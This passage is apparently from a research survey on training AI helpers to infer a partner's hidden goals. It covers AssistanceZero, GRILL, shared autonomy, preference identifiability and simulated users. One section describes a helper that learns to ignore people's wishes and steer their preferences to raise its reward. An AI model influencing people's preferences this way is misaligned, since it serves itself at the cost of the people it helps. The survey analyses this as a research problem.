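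The search scores the builder's block with the belief the helper would have after seeing it, since the builder's choice is evidence about the plan. It scores the helper's own block with the belief from before that update, so the estimate doesn't depend on which builder action the simulation drew.

After collecting episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the average over time steps of

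L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy head learns to imitate the search (λ₁ = 1), and the value head learns to predict the actual return G (λ₂ = 0.01). The goal head learns from the true plan, which the simulator reveals (λ₃ = 3), and the builder head learns from what the builder did next (λ₅ = 1). The term with λ₄ keeps the goal head close to the predictions it made when the episode took place, because it tended to overfit to the most recent houses. Its weight rises from 0 to 30 over training. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed this term, the helper built 18.1% of the house instead of 25.2%, although each figure has a margin of about five points.

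### Where the gain came from

The gain doesn't depend on extra computation while helping. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action, the helper built 27.3% of the house, as much as before. In this form, the helper doesn't use its predictions of the plan or the builder. It is a recurrent network that maps a history to an action, which is the kind of helper that supporters of the memory approach recommend. The network could represent a good policy, but finding it was difficult, so the dispute in this case is about how to train a helper rather than what the finished helper should contain.

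AssistanceZero needed memory to be useful, but memory alone wasn't enough to make a helper useful. Without its recurrent layers, AssistanceZero's contribution fell to −0.6%, so it did about as much harm as good. PPO with the same kind of memory did no better. In this game, a helper without memory still has some information about the past, because it can see which player last changed each block. This may be why PPO could do slightly better without recurrent layers.

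The results in the appendix count against the explanation that AssistanceZero won because it learned from the true plans while PPO had only the reward. Of the 21 versions of the PPO helper listed there, 16 had a goal head that learned from the true plan, as AssistanceZero's does, and the best of these built 2.8% of the house. Five pairs of versions differ only in whether they include the goal head. Adding it lowered the helper's contribution in three pairs, including the one with the best PPO helper, where the contribution fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. In the other two pairs, it changed the contribution by less than one percentage point. The best PPO helper did learn from the plan in another way, through an extra loss that compared the type of block it placed with the type in the plan.

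PPO lacked a way to turn a prediction into better actions. Its goal head shared layers with the policy, but the policy still had to learn from returns that depended largely on the builder and that at first led it to leave the site alone. AssistanceZero's policy head learns from the search instead. If the goal head assigns stone a 70% probability in some position, the search can calculate that placing it there is worth 0.4 before the helper has placed a block there. Predicting the goal probably matters because it lets the planner score actions the helper hasn't tried.

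Laidlaw and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that PPO struggles because it has to learn prediction and action at the same time from one noisy signal. Their results fit this, but AssistanceZero differs from PPO in its search, labels and losses all at once. It also trained for 8.2 million steps, two thirds more than the PPO helper, and ran around 800 million simulations in addition.

Part of AssistanceZero's lead over PPO may come from search rather than from predicting the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also used AlphaZero to train a lone builder that could see the plan and so had nothing to infer. After about 2 million training steps, it built slightly faster than the PPO builder did after 32 million. PPO may not have needed all 32 million steps, so these figures don't measure how fast each method learned.

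### The builder used in training

A helper that learns in simulation also depends on the simulated builder, because the goal head learns what that builder's actions imply about the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried eight builders. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build as fast as possible. Three imitated people, using recordings of them building alone, recordings of them building with an expert helper, or both. The recordings covered only 18 episodes with five people. The last three used *piKL*, which starts a tree search from an imitation policy to find actions that are both useful and humanlike.

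The table compares four of these builders with real people. The prediction error is a cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives people's actual actions a higher probability:

| Builder, working alone | Error in predicting people's actions | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
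| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 95% |

The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up and it falls behind real builders. piKL predicts almost as well and builds at a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero helper with each of the eight builders and tested it with all of them. Helpers trained with piKL builders did best overall, and those trained with the two reinforcement learning builders did worst. This difference comes from the builder used in training, not from separate goal prediction, so a comparison of training methods could come out differently with another builder.

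With the piKL builder, AssistanceZero built 26.0% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two helpers that learned by imitation. One had learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, and it built 2.3% of the house. The other started from the same network and then learned to copy an expert human helper. It built 2.9% with the best of 540 combinations of settings, but it had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from, so this is a weak test of imitation.

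After a practice round, sixteen people each built a house of their own four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the helper that had copied an expert, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between people, and they didn't know which helper they had. None of the helpers, including the human, had seen the houses before, according to Laidlaw and colleagues' project page. People rated the helpers' helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation helper 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

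The study shows that the method works with real people, who were particularly impressed that the helper learned from corrections. It didn't include a PPO helper, so it doesn't show how much of this success depends on separate goal prediction.

### Noise in a teammate's goal

A second experiment makes the goal gradually harder to see. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) study an agent with its own goals that must decide whether to cooperate with a teammate. Cooperating earns more if both want the same thing; otherwise, the agent should work alone. The agent needs to know its teammate's goals only to pursue its own, so this isn't a pure helping problem, but it raises the same question about how to learn those goals.

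Taylor-Davies and colleagues use two small grid games. In *cooperative reaching*, two agents can earn rewards by meeting in one of four corners, but each values only some of them. An agent can also go to the centre alone for a reward of 0.2. In *level-based foraging*, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums. Each agent wants only some kinds of fruit, and some fruits are too heavy for one agent to collect. All positions are visible in both games. The learning agent also sees a cue, a list of its teammate's goals coded as ones and zeros with random noise added to each number.

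Their method, GRILL, separates the choice of a goal from the actions needed to reach it. It has two stages:

1. Record simple hand-written agents and cut the recordings into stretches in which an agent pursues a single goal. One network gives each stretch a label, and two others use the label to reconstruct the agent's actions and the final observation. Nobody tells the networks what the goals are. The designer keeps only the network that turns a label and an observation into an action.
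2. Train a second policy with PPO to choose a label from the current observation. The network from the first stage then carries out the choice.

A variant, GRILL-M, adds a model of the teammate. A recurrent network learns to predict the teammate's next action, and the policy that chooses goals takes the network's summary of the episode as an extra input. The design comes from LIAM, a method by Papoudakis and colleagues, but GRILL-M predicts only the teammate's actions because both agents observe everything in these games.

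When the cue was clear, adding a teammate model to GRILL made little difference. GRILL and GRILL-M, the version with the model, did equally well in cooperative reaching, and GRILL-M did slightly better in foraging. Both easily beat plain PPO in foraging, while LIAM, which adds a teammate model to an ordinary policy, did not. GRILL pursued goals that were both achievable and rewarding for it more than 90% of the time. The large gain in foraging therefore came from separating goals from actions, not from modelling the teammate.

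Taylor-Davies and colleagues then raised the variance of the noise in the foraging cue from 0.05 to 1, and finally removed the cue. At a variance of 0.05, a single reading of whether the teammate wants apples is wrong about 1% of the time, if the agent treats anything above one half as a yes. At a variance of 1, it is wrong 31% of the time. The results average 20 training runs per version, with 1,000 test episodes for each of three degrees of overlap between the agents' goals:

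| Cue for the teammate's goals | Return of GRILL-M compared with GRILL |
|---|---|
| Noise variance 0.05 | +5.5% |
| Noise variance 1 | +95.2% |
| No cue | +142.6% |

The gap widened with each increase in noise. The experiment was careful in some respects, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues ran many training runs and shortened GRILL's online training to offset the recordings it learns from, so every method in the main comparison had the same total experience. The result is good evidence that a model of the teammate becomes more useful when the goal is harder to observe directly.

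But the percentages only compare GRILL-M with GRILL, so they don't measure how much return either agent loses when the goal is hidden. Suppose that with a clear cue GRILL earns 1.00 and GRILL-M, the agent with a model, earns 1.055. If noise lowers GRILL's return to 0.50, a 95.2% advantage puts GRILL-M at 0.976, a loss of only 7%. If noise lowers GRILL's return to 0.20, the same advantage puts GRILL-M at 0.39, a loss of 63%. Taylor-Davies and colleagues don't give the returns for the noise experiment, so we can't tell how much GRILL-M lost.

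The gain may also come from memory rather than from modelling the teammate. GRILL's policy has no memory, whereas GRILL-M's teammate model is recurrent. When the cue disappears, GRILL has to infer the teammate's goals from where everyone is standing at that moment, but GRILL-M can remember that the teammate has just walked past two apples to reach a plum. Memory could help even with the cue present. If the game draws new noise at each step, an agent can average 20 readings with a variance of 1 to get an estimate with a variance of 0.05, as clear as the original cue, without predicting anyone's actions.

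Mon-Williams and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, had already found that an agent with memory can adapt to its partners without a separate loss for modelling them. Across five Overcooked kitchens, their recurrent agent delivered more soup than an agent without memory and matched its partners to suitable jobs more often. Testing a recurrent version of GRILL without the prediction task would show how much of the 142.6% comes from memory alone.

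### Training the predictor and the policy together

Separate prediction doesn't have to mean separate training. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, compared ways of combining the two in a system that helps a person steer a cursor or a robot arm. One part uses Bayes' rule to estimate which target the person wants. The other part, trained with PPO, decides how far to replace the person's movement with that of an expert controller. The results were:

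| Training | Success rate | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Train the goal estimator first, then freeze it | 81.5% | 4.13 s |
| Train both parts together from scratch | 90.7% | 3.49 s |
| Train the estimator first, then both together | 94.9% | 3.08 s |

In joint training, the estimator learns partly from known goals and partly from how well the whole system performs. Farhadi and colleagues found that an estimator trained only to fit people's movements could be well calibrated and still make the controller step in at the wrong times. For example, confusing two targets does little harm in open space, but near an obstacle it may cause a collision. An estimator that also learns from the system's performance can concentrate on the distinctions that affect it.

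This favours combining the two approaches by predicting goals explicitly and using reward as an additional signal for the predictor. But the version with the frozen estimator did suspiciously badly. On test recordings, the estimator had identified the right target 91.2% of the time by the midpoint of the path. In another test, Farhadi and colleagues replaced the estimate with equal probabilities for all targets, and the system took 3.96 seconds. If both tests used the same task, the system did worse with an accurate estimate than with no information, even though the controller could have learned to ignore the estimate. Something other than separate training may have held the frozen version back. Farhadi and colleagues also prove a theorem in support of their design, but it concerns using the full belief instead of the most likely goal, which doesn't require joint training.

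Training goal prediction completely separately from action can leave the helper unable to seek information about the goal. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) trains one policy for each known combination of team and task, letting each policy see its combination, and trains a recurrent network to identify the current combination. The helper then mixes the policies according to the probabilities of their combinations. In the two-door game, this helper would do no better than guessing because none of its policies ever looks, which is also why copying a teacher that knows the goal fails.

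Their tasks are more forgiving, since the helper can correct a wrong move. In a foraging game and a predator-prey game, the hidden task specifies the side from which each team member must approach a target. The table shows the average number of steps to finish with PPO policies, and the score on a scale where 0 is a random helper and 1 is an original member of the team:

| Game and grid | Task known | Task hidden | Score with task hidden |
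|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 0.97 |
| Predator-prey, 7 × 7 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 0.95 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 0.86 |
| Predator-prey, 10 × 10 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 0.85 |

In the last game, the helper took 4.5 times as many steps when the task was hidden as when it knew the task, although episodes varied widely. This slowdown looks small in the scores only because a random helper is so slow. When the team's style was hidden instead, the same helper needed at most 23% more steps, even though the network identified tasks more easily than teams. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that certainty about the task matters more, which is plausible if an early move from the wrong side is hard to undo. Their comparison measures how much hiding the task slows a helper with separate prediction, but it doesn't include a recurrent helper trained end to end on all the tasks, which might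 have learned to wait before committing itself.

Other results are mixed. *PADiff* (2025), a method for working with unfamiliar teammates, did substantially worse when either its subgoal predictor or its team-reward predictor was removed. But removing a part from a system designed around it doesn't show how that system compares with a good one designed without the part. In the Overcooked benchmark, where transformers barely adapted to new partners, Jing and colleagues added a loss for predicting the next observation. This made results slightly steadier in familiar kitchens but didn't solve the problem in new ones. Giving algorithm distillation the partner's true actions raised its average return with new partners from 8.1 to 9.0, but lowered it in new kitchens from 2.6 to −0.5. They conclude that the difficulty has a more fundamental cause than one missing prediction task.

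### The missing experiment

A decisive comparison would train four helpers with equal experience: with and without a goal model, and with the goal visible and hidden. Suppose the scores came out like this:

| | No goal model | Goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal visible | 60 | 65 |
| Goal hidden | 10 | 30 |

Hiding the goal lowers the helper's score by 50 points without a model and by 35 with one. The model adds 20 points when the goal is hidden, but it also adds five when the goal is visible, perhaps because the extra task teaches the network useful features. Only the other 15 points come from coping better with a hidden goal. If the helper with a model and a visible goal had scored 80 instead of 65, the model would have added 20 points in both cases, and the gain with a hidden goal would not be evidence that the model compensates for not knowing the goal.

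Existing studies fill in only part of this table. The Minecraft helpers belong in the bottom row because the agents that saw the plan were building alone. The foraging experiment covers both columns but gives only the ratio between them. The coin game that Raileanu and colleagues used to test Self Other-Modeling covers more of the table, lacking only a helper with both a model and a visible goal.

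The four helpers would need the same memory, or the experiment would have the same confound as GRILL. Either all four or none would also need to use tree search. In Minecraft, it would be worth running both versions, because comparing AssistanceZero with a search helper that sees the plan would show how much AssistanceZero loses by having to predict it.

The comparison should also give both methods access to θ during training. A goal model uses θ as a label, so it should be compared with a recurrent helper whose critic receives θ. In Laidlaw and colleagues' PPO runs, the critic was a head on the helper's own network and didn't receive the plan. If a critic that received it brought PPO close to 27%, that would support using the simulator's information in training, and a separate goal predictor would be only one way to do so.

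Equal experience can mean the same number of training steps or the same computing time. These can differ enormously, since AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations for every real step in training. A designer who learns from real people will care mostly about steps, while one with a fast simulator will care more about computing time. It would be best to publish the score throughout training against both measures. If end-to-end learning eventually catches up, the advantage of separate goal prediction is speed. If a gap remains after both curves have flattened, that would suggest end-to-end learning gets stuck.

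The experiment also needs equal tuning effort for each method and enough training runs to rule out luck. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used 20 runs per method, which would be a good standard for the grid games but would take a lot of compute in Minecraft.

Laidlaw and colleagues have released the game, the simulated builders and the training programs as *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*. The game runs about 100 times faster than Minecraft, and the network already has an input for the plan, which builders use and helpers don't. The useful experiment that needs the least compute would be to train a PPO helper that receives the plan, with the same builder and the same 4.9 million steps. If that helper also built almost nothing, the hidden goal would not be PPO's main problem in this game.

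## What happens when the helper misreads behaviour?

In Minecraft, AssistanceZero helped best when its simulated training partner built structures the way a person would. Every method that learns from behaviour needs the behaviour it assumes or trains on to resemble the real partner's. A goal predictor needs a model of how goals lead to actions, and a helper trained end to end learns one from its training partners. If that model is wrong, the helper can observe for a long time, update its belief correctly and still serve the wrong goal.

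### Different values, same behaviour

In the two-door game, 80% of the agent's moves point to the door it wants. Suppose we didn't know this and only saw that 80% of an agent's moves point to the red door. The agent may want the red door and be right 80% of the time, or it may want the blue door and be right 20% of the time. Both explanations give every sequence of moves the same probability, so watching for longer can't show which is true. If the agent is right 20% of the time but the helper assumes 80%, the helper opens the wrong door 16 times in 17 and earns −1.18 on average.

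Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees at most the policy p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So even if we knew what a person would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function.

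Take an agent that always walks straight to the red door. At least four explanations fit:

| What the agent values | How it chooses actions | Useful help |
|---|---|---|
| The red room | As well as possible | Open the red door |
| The blue room | As badly as possible | Open the blue door |
| Nothing | Out of habit | None |
| Each step it happens to take, for its own sake | Takes the most rewarding next step | Let it walk |

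Preferring the simplest explanation would not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra characters, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The last two can be derived almost directly from the policy. Since every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, these two are close to the shortest possible.

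For a real person, a sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify when the person's planning goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good model of a person's planning would have to include facts like these. This argument is informal, but the sign reversal alone shows that a helper can't work out which door to open by choosing the simplest explanation. An observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or rationality that don't come from the observations.

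### Assumptions that narrow the choice

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for plausible assumptions about how people plan that would let an observer infer their values. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to identify the person's values, because someone who always does the best thing for one set of values behaves exactly like someone who always does the worst thing for the opposite values, and both plan consistently. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks.

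They then trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning and used it to infer rewards from behaviour. The learned planner sometimes led to better estimates than a wrong assumption about the person's biases. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the estimates more than learning the biases improved them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes skipping the planner and learning the mapping from behaviour to rewards directly, using tasks with known rewards.

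In a simulator every reward is known, so the ambiguity never comes up in training. But the designer makes a normative assumption in choosing how the simulated agent acts on θ, and the ambiguity returns when the helper works with a person who acts on their values differently.

People also act on each other's values. Someone carrying plates to a table may want the table set, or may be doing a flatmate a favour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models an agent's reward as its own reward plus a weight λ times the average reward of the others in its group. A negative λ means the agent wants to harm them. Observing one group isn't enough to separate an agent's own reward from its concern for others. If each agent is observed in two groups that are different enough, its own reward is identifiable up to a constant. In the best case,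 this takes one extra agent and three groups.

When Villin and Dimitrakakis tried to produce altruistic behaviour using estimates that mixed up the two kinds of motive, the resulting policies could be adversarial. Their proof still assumes that the agents respond to each other in a particular, nearly rational way. Observing more groups can therefore replace some assumptions about people's motives, but not the assumption that people act on those motives fairly well.

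### How much a wrong model costs

Most errors are milder than a reversed sign. A helper that expects moves to be right 80% of the time earns 0 with an agent whose moves are right only 60% of the time, when it could have earned 0.1. It can't detect the error from its own belief, because it is 94% confident whenever it opens a door. If the moves were right 55% of the time, the same rule would earn −0.20, which is worse than guessing. Underestimating the agent's accuracy is safer in this game. A helper that expects 60% when the truth is 80% acts on the first move and earns 0.5, compared with the best possible 0.588.

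Keeping a full probability distribution over values doesn't solve the problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to keep one for problems as large as video games played from raw pixels. But the distribution relies on the usual formula for noisy choice, and it will be too narrow if the reliability parameter β is too high.

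In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study whether small errors in a model of human behaviour cause only small errors in the inferred values. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. However, the proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

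The good news is a bound for better-behaved cases:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

Here θ* is the person's true reward parameters and θ̃ is the estimate. KL measures how far the person's actual policy π* is from the assumed policy π̃, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c comes from a condition on both policies called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that once raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. When the condition holds, halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the values.

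Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their tests with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, with either simulated biases or human data. This is fairly good evidence that goal inference can tolerate a slightly wrong model. The helper may still help poorly, though, because, as they point out, a small disagreement about rewards can cause a large difference in performance in some environments.

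Larger errors in the robot's model of the person matter more. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew which bias a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead is on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. They see only the bottom reward and walk to it. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much better, although the person never considered it.

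Watching the same person make more such trips would only make the robot more certain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that an estimate based on the wrong decision model is still well defined but may not be the agent's actual reward function.

### Rare goals

A helper can also fail agents with unusual goals even when it understands behaviour perfectly. Suppose that 90% of agents want the red door and moves are still right 80% of the time. Opening the red door at once earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while watching the agent first earns at most about 0.76. The helper that maximises average reward therefore never watches, and it opens the wrong door for every agent that wants blue.

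The designer can change this by reweighting training, so that agents who want blue come up more often than they do in reality. If they make up 20% of training episodes, the best helper starts with a belief of 0.8 in red, as if it had already seen one move in that direction. It opens the red door once red leads by one move, or the blue door once blue leads by three. With half the episodes for each goal, the helper returns to the usual rule of waiting for a lead of two. The average in the last column is for the real population, in which 90% want red:

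| Share of training agents who want blue | Reward if the agent wants red | Reward if it wants blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.171 | 0.753 |
| 50% | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers the average by only 0.047 and improves the result for the minority by 1.171. Many designers would accept that trade, but the first row scores higher under the assistance game's objective, which measures only the average. The reweighted helper's beliefs are deliberately inaccurate, so a designer who checks only calibration would mistake the reweighting for an error.

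This problem can occur whether or not the helper predicts goals explicitly. An end-to-end learner gets its prior from the frequency of goals in training, so it will neglect people whose goals are underrepresented in the simulator. With an explicit predictor, the designer can at least inspect the prior and replace it without retraining the predictor from scratch.

### Values that change

An agent may also change its mind. Suppose the helper holds one of the doors open and can switch at any time. After the helper has seen ten moves in a row towards red, the agent decides that it wants blue. A helper that assumes a fixed goal now has odds of about a million to one in favour of red, and it must see ten moves towards blue before it considers the two goals equally likely.

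If the helper instead allows for a 10% chance that the goal changes between moves, it mixes its belief before each update:

b′(red) = 0.9 · b(red) + 0.1 · b(blue)

The helper's belief in red then never rises above about 0.96. One move towards blue lowers it to 0.63, and a second to 0.28, so the helper switches doors after two moves. However, two accidental moves towards blue would also make it switch. A recurrent helper can learn this kind of forgetting from reward if the simulated agents sometimes change goals.

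The problem is harder when the helper causes the change. Suppose that 90% of agents who find the wrong door open decide they prefer that room, and the designer computes the reward from their final preference. Opening a door at random now earns 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9 on average. Looking first can't earn more than this, because a look subtracts 0.1 and the reward can't exceed 1. The helper learns to ignore what agents want and let them adjust, although this earns an average of 0 when judged by their original goals.

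*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem using a model in which the reward function can change over time. If a training method wrongly assumes that preferences are fixed, it can implicitly reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want. In the two-door game, scoring the helper by the original goal would remove that incentive, but the helper would then still hold the red door open for someone who had sincerely changed their mind. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

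*The Specification Trap* (2025) therefore objects that assistance games represent uncertainty about human preferences but still optimise against a fixed model of them. The objection is fair for most of the helpers described so far, which train with one θ per episode. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse a game in which θ can change, but their low-regret guarantees assume that the sequence of values is fixed in advance, so the assistant can't influence it.

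### When the helped agent teaches

So far, the helper has tried to interpret behaviour that wasn't meant to inform it. A person who knows that a helper is watching may choose actions partly to communicate with it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass.

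Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that grass is forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person isn't teaching (a *literal* reading), the probability rises to 0.67. If it assumes they are (a *pragmatic* reading), it rises to 1. A literal robot therefore learns less than it could from a teacher, while a pragmatic robot can become certain that grass is forbidden even when the person wasn't teaching.

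Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how much a helper can lose by reading behaviour literally. In their building task, two blocks are already in place, and the human and then the robot add one each. One plan is wide and needs both new blocks at the side. The other is tall and needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

A person working alone on the wide plan puts the next block at the side. With the tall plan, they could equally well start with the side or the top. If the robot's prior for the wide plan is b and it sees a block placed at the side, a literal reading gives a belief of

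b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall plan. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot adds the side block and again completes the tall plan. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the wide plan built. Choosing perfectly doesn't help, because the formula already assumes the person does so.

Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, reasons through four steps:

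1. Work out what a person would do alone with each plan.
2. Work out how a literal robot would respond to each action, assuming that it sometimes picks a worse response.
3. Work out which action a person would choose if they expected that robot.
4. Interpret the real person's action as the choice from step 3.

In the third step, with b = 0.2 and a moderately noisy literal robot, a person with the tall plan expects a total reward of 1.76 from starting at the top and 1.32 from starting at the side, because the top block rules out the wide plan. A person with the wide plan expects −0.24 from the top and 0.68 from the side. If people always choose the better option, a top block means the tall plan and a side block means the wide one, so the robot is certain after one action, whatever its prior.

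That certainty depends on people choosing very reliably. Under the same formulas with β = 10, a side block raises the robot's belief in the wide plan from 0.2 to 0.95. With β = 1, the same block raises that belief only to 0.31, and the robot still builds the tall plan.

The method does as well as a robot that knows the plan, which is the best possible result, if every goal has its own signal and sending the signal doesn't reduce the reward. The computation grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. In the two-door game, the agent could use its first move as a signal if its moves never went wrong, but they go wrong 20% of the time, so no convention can make one move conclusive.

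The method also has to be right about whether people teach. These are the average total rewards in the building task with b = 0.2, if the robot always picks its best response and the people who teach use the convention above:

| Robot's reading | People who build as if alone | People who teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worse with the first group because half of the people with the tall plan start at the side and get the wrong building. It is the better choice only if more than half of people teach.

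Milli and Dragan proved that, in every game with a shared reward, a pragmatic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a teaching person. The proof requires only that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and that a literal robot does no worse with a teaching person than with a literal one.

Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or worth −2 points, and the robot had to work out which of the eight possible reward functions applied. Some people only earned points for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would watch them. The pragmatic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, did worse than the literal robot, which assumes they aren't, when people weren't teaching. It did no better when they were. Milli and Dragan suspect that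 people vary in how much they teach, but estimating this separately for each person didn't help. They also show that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse inferences about their values.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the building task, people with the unlikely plan always get what they want from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one. But they test the method only in calculations with idealised people, so Milli and Dragan's data are the better guide to how real people would fare. A literal reading seems safer unless the designer can tell users what the signals mean.

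### Practice with varied hidden preferences

A designer who doesn't trust any single model of people can train the helper with many different models. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner its own hidden reward function in the game Overcooked. The designer lists events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and draws a random weight for each. The partner learns to maximise the weighted total while a teammate learns to maximise the ordinary game score. An algorithm then removes partners that behave too much alike, and the helper trains with the rest.

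Yu and colleagues proved that any fixed way of playing is a reasonable response to some hidden reward function. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but here the ambiguity is useful because the helper needs practice with a certain kind of behaviour, and a simulated partner can provide it whether or not it behaves that way for the same reason as a real person.

One kitchen offers onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. With earlier methods, every training partner learned to make only onion soup. Helpers trained with these partners added onions even when a new partner put tomatoes in the pot, which ruined the soup. With a scripted partner that only handled tomatoes, three of the earlier methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3, while Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 277.9. In onion-only kitchens, with partners that imitated recorded human play, Hidden-Utility Self-Play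 did about as well as the best of the other methods in two kitchens and slightly better in a third.

In a study, 60 participants preferred its helper when they could play however they liked. In the tomato kitchen, that helper was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot already containing some. In another kitchen with several recipes, it scored 382.5 with people, while the others scored 317 to 324.

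The varied partners made training noisier. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training became unstable and failed in three of the five kitchens, so Yu and colleagues used 300. They also gave the critic privileged information, the partner's identity. A more basic limitation is that the helper's reward was the game score, not the partner's hidden reward. It learned to work with someone who likes tomatoes because that produces more soup, and training would not reward it for respecting a preference that lowered the score.

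### Simulated users for language-model assistants

Language-model assistants also train with simulated partners, usually another language model instructed to play a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. Each simulated user had an intent taken from a real conversation. The assistant saw only the conversation, while the models that scored it also saw the intent. The intents, the scoring and the initial assistant, a small model with 3 billion parameters, stayed the same. Only how the simulated users acted on their intents changed, which makes this an unusually direct test of this section's question.

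Three of the simulators were role-playing models. The fourth was a model fine-tuned on messages that real users had written to chatbots. Suh and colleagues compared the trained assistants on 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for a good answer:

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.1% |
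| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a personality description | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The requests and the fine-tuning data came from separate parts of the same collection of conversations, and this shared source may have favoured the fine-tuned simulator. The study with 283 people is therefore more convincing. Participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play one.

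Training with the role-play simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but the assistant scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-play simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one. A designer who tested both assistants only with the role-play simulator would see almost no difference between them.

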